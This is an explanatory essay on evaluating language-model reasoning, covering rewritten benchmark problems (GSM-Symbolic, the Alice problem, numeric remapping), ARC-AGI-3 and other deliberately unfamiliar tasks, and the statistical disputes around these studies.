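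The argument is valid, but the experiment depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept correctly also understand it. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply and that the study has no human scores for comparison. The post also criticizes the doubling of the error rates, though it mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates as well.

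The tasks also differ in difficulty. One game theory task requires a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers, which is much harder than defining Pareto optimality. Another condition, that no number may appear twice in a symmetric game, is impossible to meet because both players in such a game have the same set of payoffs. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those in psychology. Some classification labels are also debatable because they depend on whether psychologists thought a Reddit post showed, for example, "naive cynicism".

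Another test in the same study avoids some of these problems. The researchers asked a model for examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation to classify what it had written. No human has to judge the answers, and the model chooses its own examples. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. Difficult questions can't easily explain such a high rate for GPT-4o, but o3-mini's result suggests that not all language models have this problem.

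The study's automated test gave a less favourable result for o3-mini. Each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answered them and then graded its own answers. It also graded versions of those answers that it had been told to edit to include a subtle mistake. A grade counted as wrong if the model rejected its original answer or accepted the edited one. This happened 33% of the time for o3-mini and 31% on average. In one example, a model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer as wrong. The researchers call these rates a lower bound on misunderstanding, but the rates include cases where a model failed to insert a real mistake and then graded the answer as correct. Those cases may reflect trouble with the editing instruction rather than with the concept.

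*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on markets in which competing sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini stated the relevant principle correctly in 37 of 135 cases but made the correct choice in only one. The newer GPT-5-mini stated it about as often, in 36 cases, but chose correctly in 20.

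## Rewriting test problems without making them harder

Changing only a problem's names, numbers or wording is a gentler edit than replacing an answer option, and it keeps the task the same. A model that can work out the cost of six pens at 40 cents each should also be able to work out the cost of seven pencils at 30 cents each, so a lower score on the new version suggests that the model was recalling the original answer.

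This inference holds only if the rewrite is as hard as the original, has one defensible answer, and lowers the score by more than chance would. Each condition can fail. Changing six pens at 40 cents to seven pencils at 38 cents makes the arithmetic harder. An added clause about last year's price may leave a careful reader unsure which price to use. And if a model solves 80% of such problems, its scores on two equally hard sets of 100 will differ by at least five points about four times in ten by chance.

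### New numbers for old problems

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and many later models may have trained on some of them. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested models on GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand newly written problems of the same kind. They matched the two sets on several properties, including how often people solved the problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

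In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the conventions of a task, for example by asking for addition in base 9. The digits in base 9 run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine, so 14 + 26 = 41. Models did consistently worse under the altered conventions, though often still better than chance. People also find base 9 harder because they have had little practice with it, so the comparison doesn't hold difficulty constant.

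In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and automatically filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Most of the 25 models they tested scored higher on the original questions than on the variants. The researchers concluded that language models do not perform formal reasoning.

Ivanova and colleagues disputed this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). One original question has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. Its template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original question, and most variants require larger sums. They used the error rate of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on plain addition to estimate that it would get all the sums in this template right 82.1% of the time,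 compared with 86.6% for more suitable numbers. The difference is 4.5 points, assuming flawless reasoning, and the model's total drop on the benchmark was 5.9 points. However, the same estimate for Llama-3-8B gave a difference of less than one point, and the analysis covers only one of the 100 templates.

The two groups also disagree about noise. An appendix to *GSM-Symbolic* reports that nearly all the drops are statistically significant, but the test it uses treats each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact. The appendix acknowledges that the drops would not be significant under the critics' preferred test, which allows for chance in both scores. It adds that extensive statistical testing has little value for the paper's main point.

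Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant difference between originals and variants. They confirmed that the variants use larger numbers overall. After they adjusted for this, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models. For two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

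So the general claim was too strong, although a drop that isn't significant may still be real. A test with 100 templates would often miss a loss of two or three points. But the fact that most models' scores moved in the same direction is weak evidence of a real drop, because the models all answered the same 100 questions, and harder arithmetic would lower all their scores together.

Newer models lose very little accuracy on these variants. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 problems, and the model's accuracy fell by 1.3 points when it reasoned in words.

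### Irrelevant clauses that may be relevant

In *GSM-Symbolic*, adding a supposedly irrelevant clause to the questions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%, and other models lost up to 65%. Apple did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 similar ones and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on them. The scores fell about as much as in the original study.

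Many of the clauses were not clearly irrelevant, though. In one, reviewers had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. GPT-5.5, used as an auditor, labeled only 117 of the 945 clauses truly irrelevant. On those questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Opus, used as a second auditor, kept about a third of the questions, and the result was the same. Strict filtering might also have removed the clauses most likely to mislead a careless solver, and the replication didn't use Apple's questions. Still, ambiguity seems to explain most of the drop in this replication and probably a good part of the original one.

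### The Alice problem

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences with a much simpler problem. Alice has four brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has Alice's two sisters and Alice, so the answer is three. In general, if Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, the answer is $M+1$.

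The researchers wrote four versions that differed only in these numbers, none of them above 7. They tested every model on each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts. GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never, whether the prompt encouraged careful thought or asked for only the answer. GPT-4o averaged 59% across the versions, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

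Noise can't explain this. GPT-4 made 60 attempts at each version, which gives a margin of error of at most 13 points. Nor can ambiguity, because a reader who wonders about half-siblings should wonder equally about every version. To check whether the models lacked some basic skill, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence and changed the question:

| Question | Answer | With four brothers and two sisters |
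|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? (the original) | $M+1$ | 3 |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | $N$ | 4 |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | $N+M$ | 6 |
| How many girls are there? | $M+1$ | 3 |

Models that nearly always failed the original problem did well on the three control questions, and their scores hardly varied when the numbers changed. The models could therefore read the numbers, add them, and count Alice as a girl. The remaining difficulty seems to be working out the family relations from the brother's perspective.

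Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognize that the four versions share one structure. Another possibility is that a model gives nearly equal weight to $M$ and $M+1$, and associations with particular numbers determine which it outputs, much as common phrases influenced GPT-4's decoding of ciphers. Either way, the model has no dependable procedure. Four versions are too few to show which numbers cause errors or why, and the researchers acknowledge the lack of variety as their main limitation.

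The researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved all four versions almost every time, even with Bob in place of Alice. But it failed badly on some versions of a closely related problem that featured both Alice and Bob and had not yet been published. To see whether training on the published problem could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. The model went from near-zero to near-perfect scores on most versions of the original problem but still did poorly on the related one. Training on the published problem would therefore be enough to explain Sonnet's scores, though the experiment doesn't show that Sonnet had trained on it.

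To test models trained to reason at length, the researchers used newer problems with the same structure, including one about male and female friends instead of brothers and sisters. The table compares average scores on the friends problem with scores on two sets of much harder mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
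| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The reasoning models did much better on average than ordinary ones, and even the largest ordinary models stayed below 20% on a mixture of three such problems. But most reasoning models' scores varied greatly with the numbers in the problem. Models that had only supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, such as s1.1-32B, varied about as much as models that also had reinforcement learning. Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, scored above 70% with little variation, though the researchers could not rule out contamination. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

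A model that made only occasional mistakes would score far above 0.3%, so this one presumably misread the problem in the same way nearly every time. Its scores of 94% and 73% on competition mathematics did not indicate this problem.

### Automatic and graded rewrites

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, June 2026) removed the need for handmade templates. A language model writes a formula for each problem, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer. The language model then proposes new small numbers, and the program recalculates the answer and edits the text. For example, in one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the rewrite, she sells 30 in April and a fifth as many in May, for a total of 36.

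Gemma4 31B, DeepSeek-R1 70B and GPT-OSS 120B were tested on 732 rewritten GSM8K problems. All were drawn from problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form, and the reported drops are measured from 100%.

| Model | Original problems, whole sample | Rewritten problems | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
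| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |

Neither Gemma4 nor DeepSeek-R1 had solved all these problems, so 100% is the wrong baseline for them. Their true baselines probably lie between their scores on the whole sample and 100%, which would put Gemma4's drop between 7 and 26 points and DeepSeek-R1's between 2 and 19.

GPT-OSS's drop is also somewhat inflated, because some of its original successes were lucky. Suppose it solves 90% of problems every time and the other 10% half the time. It will get 95% right on the first run. If the researchers then give it exactly those problems again, unchanged, it will get about 97% of them right:

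$$\frac{0.90+0.05\times 0.5}{0.95}\approx 0.974$$

In this invented example, selection accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Rerunning the original problems would have measured this directly.

Faulty rewrites may account for some of the rest. Automatic checks rejected 61% of the GSM8K rewrites but only 4% to 6% of those from two simpler collections, MAWPS and MultiArith, and some faulty ones may have passed. Barker and colleagues also note that some models' answers were cut off or hard to parse. The GSM8K result is therefore a reason to inspect the failures by hand. On the two simpler collections, every model solved more than 96% of the rewritten problems, so new numbers alone caused almost no loss there.

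*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) expanded the 100 original questions behind *GSM-Symbolic* into 4,473 tests. It used paraphrase, typing errors, altered layout, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions, each at up to five levels of strength. Another group of questions had no answer. The models tested were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi4-mini.

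The table gives accuracy, with more weight on tests in which more of the text changed.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 89% | 72% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 92% | 87% | 69% |
| Typing errors | 99% | 94% | 85% | 47% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 97% | 95% | 68% | 73% |
| Padding | 99% | 93% | 65% | 78% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87% | 74% | 69% | 56% |

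Rewrites that kept the task the same had almost no effect on the two stronger models. Conflicting instructions, however, can change the task, since they include commands to ignore the problem or use another operation, and it is debatable whether a model that obeys them has reasoned badly.

The models were much better at recognizing that a question was unanswerable when information was missing than when its premise was impossible. All four recognized missing information more than 90% of the time. The three larger models recognized impossible premises only 7% to 8% of the time, while Phi4-mini, strangely, did so 47% of the time. Given an impossible premise, the larger models usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The prompt asked for a final number, which may have encouraged this, although the same prompt didn't stop them from pointing out missing information. These rates also call for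 caution because GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, graded the answers.

Results are similar for harder problems and stronger changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to competition mathematics problems, and average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models lost far more, and some scored zero on certain transformations. But the transformations include ciphers and reversed text, which a solver has to decode first, so the altered problems are harder. For *MathAdv* (2026), experts rewrote theorem-proving problems while preserving the mathematics. Most models solved the original but failed the rewrite more often than the reverse, though the counts were small.

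Further training can make a model much less sensitive to wording. *Beyond Compression* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on three paraphrases of each mathematics problem, with 16 attempts at each. The base model solved every paraphrase at least once for 26% of problems. This rose to 58% after supervised fine-tuning and 84% for the final model. Among problems that a model could solve in at least one wording, the share that it failed in another wording fell from 51% for the base model to 6% for the final model.

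### Medical questions with a misleading pattern

A question can also resemble a familiar case but have a different answer. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 medical questions of this kind. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which often points to bleeding in the brain, but the patient is described as having no brain. In response to another, about taking blood pressure on an amputated limb, OpenAI's o1 claimed that it can be measured on the forehead with special cuffs, which do not exist.

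Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. These models are now old, and the study does not show how current ones would do.

Judging by the physicians' score, the questions were hard or debatable for people too. Just over half of the questions include the option of seeking more information, and doctors can reasonably differ about when they know enough to act. On 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians were wrong. The researchers argue that these 20 are not flawed, because DeepSeek-R1 was usually either consistently right or consistently wrong on them. But a good model would also look consistently wrong if the answer key were wrong.

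The physicians averaged 36% on those 20 questions and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the 20, which implies about 52% on the rest, so its errors didn't follow what the physicians found difficult. This is consistent with misleading patterns causing the errors, but there are no matched questions without those patterns to confirm it.

### Humanity's First Exam

The strongest current models rarely fail simple problems, so Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how often they succeed on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* contains 544 short prompts, such as a request to count the mugs without steam in a picture, in 136 families. Each family has one original prompt and three variants that require the same skill. The researchers gave each prompt to 18 models six times.

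They report two kinds of score. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ are. If a model gets $c$ of its six attempts at a prompt right, the estimate for four attempts is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

A prompt's value is 1 if all six attempts are correct, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 if three or fewer are. Family pass^4 multiplies the values for the four prompts in a family, so it estimates the chance of getting 16 attempts right, four at each prompt. A single error in 24 attempts cuts a family's score from 1 to 1/3.

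The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, which requires 16 correct attempts. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right about 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}\approx0.61$). The models did much better than this because their errors tend to recur on the same prompts.

A fairer comparison allows for errors that recur on the same prompt but assumes that results on the four prompts in a family are independent. The expected score is then the average single-prompt pass^4, raised to the fourth power.

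| Model | Single attempts correct | Expected if all 16 attempts are independent | Expected if only the prompts are independent | Measured family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

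All five models beat the last of these expectations by two or three points. The models' failures on individual prompts, compounded by multiplying four scores together, are therefore enough to explain the entire 14-point shortfall from a perfect score.

Kelly and colleagues argue that top models rarely lack the underlying ability, because nearly every family of four prompts has at least one success in 16 attempts. But a model that always fails one prompt in a family and always solves the other three also meets that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this pattern. It solves 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts and 97.5% in all four, so nearly all its errors come from about 11 prompts that it fails almost every time.

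Some of these prompts may be harder than others in the same family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 errors in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together caused 11. Models from different companies are unlikely to share such a specific gap by accident, so it seems more likely that the variant is harder. Human testers attempted only the original prompts, so their results can't confirm this. They answered 91% of the originals in the final set correctly, after the researchers had removed any that fewer than three of four people solved.

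The researchers also kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and they filtered the variants in a similar way, so the prompts don't represent everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models evaluated came out after prompt collection ended, but they may share weaknesses with the models used for selection. The scores therefore measure how consistently models handle prompts that some models are known to fail, and probably overstate how often they fail on ordinary simple tasks.

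Claude Fable 5.2, used as a judge, attributed 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models to misperceiving an image, which has little to do with memorized text. Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, put the share at 72%. More reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55% to 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the textbook solution to an altered riddle or accepted a false premise, which is much closer to the failure that rewritten problems are meant to expose.

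## Tasks built to be unfamiliar

A model has probably trained on problems of the same kind as a rewritten problem. Some researchers instead invent tasks with rules that nobody has used before. A solver has to work out the rules, or at least apply them for the first time, during the test, and a model can't recall the answers because nobody has written them down. If the task also needs no special knowledge, ordinary people can attempt it, and their results give some idea of how hard it is.

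### Games without instructions

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

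ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a player gets a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require combining what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable objects. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. Language models receive each frame as text, and are told little more in their prompt than that they are playing a game and should win.

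The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If $h$ is the number taken by the median first-time human player who completed a level, and $a$ is the number taken by the model, then ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the level score as

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

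At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The scoring formula gives little weight to early levels and heavily penalizes taking more actions than the human. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the total. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, with three times as many actions as the human, would score about 0.5%. So the models may have learned something about the opening levels, though they clearly finished very few of the later ones.

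The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers, usually out of about ten, completed each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 (42%) reached the end. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, and the private games used for official scores are harder. Some testers might have done better with more patience, since the median unsuccessful attempt lasted less than six minutes. Still, a model that scores 100% has done much better than a typical tester, because the human baseline for each level includes only the people who completed it.

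### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports results for a standard setup, which is the same for every model, and an adapted setup, which uses features that each developer built for its own models.

| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
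| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about new AI models, had earlier reported 79% for Fable 5.2. The model's 97.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't state the setup. That score is presumably from the adapted version, since it is so far above the standard one.

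The adapted setup changes what a model can remember. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 frames would fit. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

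ARC Prize replied that its standard setup leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. That is a good reason to use the standard setup for ranking models, but the adapted setup seems better for judging how they handle unfamiliar rules, because human testers also remembered their thinking from the previous move. Both setups use the same weights and neither gives the model information about the game, so GPT-6 Astra's extra 37 points came from retaining more of its earlier reasoning.

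ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard setup and 96.7% in the adapted one. There should be little private reasoning to keep in that case, so the summaries may account for much of the gain.

In the adapted setup, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with $13 per attempted game for a human tester before bonuses.

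### Learning new rules or practising similar games

The rise may have happened because the models became much better at working out unfamiliar rules, or because their developers trained them on similar games.

The design of the test favours the first, because the official scores come from 55 private games that the Foundation deliberately made unlike the public ones. Astra's notes also look like those of a player figuring out a game. In the game s5i5, it recorded the lengths of the moving parts and the position of each control. In a separate test, Astra could write and run code while playing tu93, a maze with guards. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added programs for fighting and for predicting patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. But s5i5 and tu93 are both public games, released about six months before ARC Prize published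 Astra's results, so its training data could have included them.

An open model has also done well without any training on the test games. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built a system in which a model tries a few actions at a time and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition. This is good evidence that a model can learn a game's rules while playing. It is weaker evidence of how a model would do on a test that nobody had prepared it for, because Frieder designed the system for ARC tasks, and one of the two selected submissions switched partway through to weights trained with reinforcement learning.

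Several models do well on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but very badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the first and 2.55% on the second, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. This is some evidence that high scores on the puzzles don't reflect a general ability to work out new rules, since one might expect such an ability to carry over more. However, the games also require exploration and a long memory, and they are scored much more strictly.

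The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, found Astra impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) added that the key question was how robustly Astra could build such models of a game, and that nobody knew the answer.

The two explanations are compatible. Even after training on thousands of similar games, a model still has to infer the rules of a new one to score near 100%. Practice could teach it useful habits, such as trying every key once and treating the first level as a tutorial. It would then be learning new rules within a familiar kind of task. A better test of the first explanation would be a kind of game that developers didn't anticipate. OpenAI mentions one case that comes fairly close, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel,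 and people have written a great deal about the original.

### Invented languages

Languages are easier to invent than games, and a program can generate an unlimited number of them. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested language models on very simple formal languages drawn at random. One such language might consist of all strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. The models saw example strings and had to work out which others fit. They did worse than n-gram models, which only count how often short sequences of symbols occur. Because the rules were simple, complexity is unlikely to explain the failure. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

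Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described invented languages in plain English, without examples, and chose rules that made the correct output look very unlike ordinary text.

The researchers built one language from pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might use such pairs merely because they appeared in the prompt, so the researchers compared three prompts. The first asked for an ordinary story, the second asked for the same but included the list of rare pairs, and the third asked for a story in the invented language. Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The table shows the median share of listed pairs among the letter pairs in the cleaned outputs.

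| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list in prompt | Story in invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Including the list in the prompt had a small effect, while telling the models to use it had a very large one. The exception was Llama, the only model without instruction training, whose median was 0.04% for the invented language. The researchers couldn't reliably distinguish those outputs from the ordinary stories it wrote with the list in the prompt.

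Another language required a second, irrelevant verb with the ending "-qw", and all the models produced some of these double verbs. The hardest task was a translation whose correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, and some models' answers matched the answer key exactly. The researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts.

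Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models form abstractions based on the meaning of the instructions. The exact translations are good evidence for this, since neither copying the prompt nor imitating common text would produce them. The rest of the evidence is weaker. Instructions to write with a given list of items are common in ordinary training data, so a model could follow such an instruction without having learned to handle new rules in general. The researchers also counted translations as successful if they were closer to the answer key than random strings were, which is a low bar. They describe their results as proof that such abstraction exists, not that it is reliable.

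The two studies don't contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues asked models to infer a rule from examples, while Zimmerman and colleagues stated the rule and asked models to apply it. Comparing a model with n-gram counts is also a much harder test than comparing it with random strings.

### Known methods and new ones in mathematics

A task can also be unfamiliar because it needs a different method. In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues used programs to generate mathematics problems that depart from a model's training in three ways:

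- Exploratory problems need a known method on a harder case. For example, a model might practise counting the rectangles whose corners lie on the corners of a regular octagon (there are 6), then do the same for a twelve-sided polygon (15).
- Compositional problems combine skills that the model practised separately, such as finding a greatest common divisor and solving an equation.
- Transformative problems defeat the practised method. A model that has learned to count by listing every case might get a problem with far too many cases to list, where an argument from symmetry gives the answer quickly.

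The researchers trained small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, using about 1,000 problems at a time. The models improved clearly on exploratory problems, much less on compositional ones, and little or not at all on transformative ones.

This pattern is expected, since reinforcement learning can't strengthen a method that the model never tries. The old method also always worked in training, as counting a king as 10 did in the card game. The results are therefore better evidence about narrow training than about what language models can do in general. Harder cases and problems that need new methods also differ in difficulty, so the three kinds of problem don't differ only in how novel they are.

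### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

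The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), made two main objections. The first was that the models had run out of tokens. A tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, and the researchers required a complete list. At ten tokens per move, 10 disks need about 10,000 tokens and 13 disks need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. But accuracy had already collapsed by 10 disks, so the limit can't be the whole explanation unless the models wrote the list several times while reasoning. Small errors probably matter more. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would get all 1,023 moves for 10 disks right only 36% of the time.

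Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program to solve a much larger tower. This avoids the length problem, but many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so the models may have recalled one.

The second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. If the boat holds three, six or more pairs can't all get across, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for failing. This was an error in the test, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

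Later work supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the puzzles were solvable. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. Meyerson and colleagues then solved a 20-disk tower without error in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They made a separate request for each of the 1,048,575 moves and used voting among several answers to catch mistakes. The model could therefore apply the rule but had difficulty applying it many times in a row, as small models did with long routes. This is a limitation, but it isn't evidence that reasoning models only imitate reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of how models handle unfamiliar tasks, because its rules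 and solution are well known.

### Why novelty expires

Once a test is public, developers can train on tasks like it, even if the official questions stay secret. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple method in which developers ask a model to invent more tasks of the same kind and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of tasks, which may cover the range of possible questions so densely that a secret question is hardly new.

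The Foundation believes this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour codes from ARC tasks, such as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently been trained on ARC data, but this doesn't show how much the data raised its score.

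Competition results show how much specialized preparation can raise scores. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. That is higher than the 2025 winning score, though on a different leaderboard, and a model that small is unlikely to have much general reasoning ability.

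ARC-AGI-3 has several protections against this. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one. The Foundation never counts results on the public games, and it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also tested how well specialized preparation transfers. Researchers designed supporting software for models around three of the public games, then tried it on the others. With the software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game.

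These measures keep the test unfamiliar for longer, but not indefinitely, since anyone can study the public games and build more. Randomly generated languages have the same weakness, because even though each language is new, a developer who knows how the program generates them can train a model on any number of them. The usual response is to replace the test, and ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

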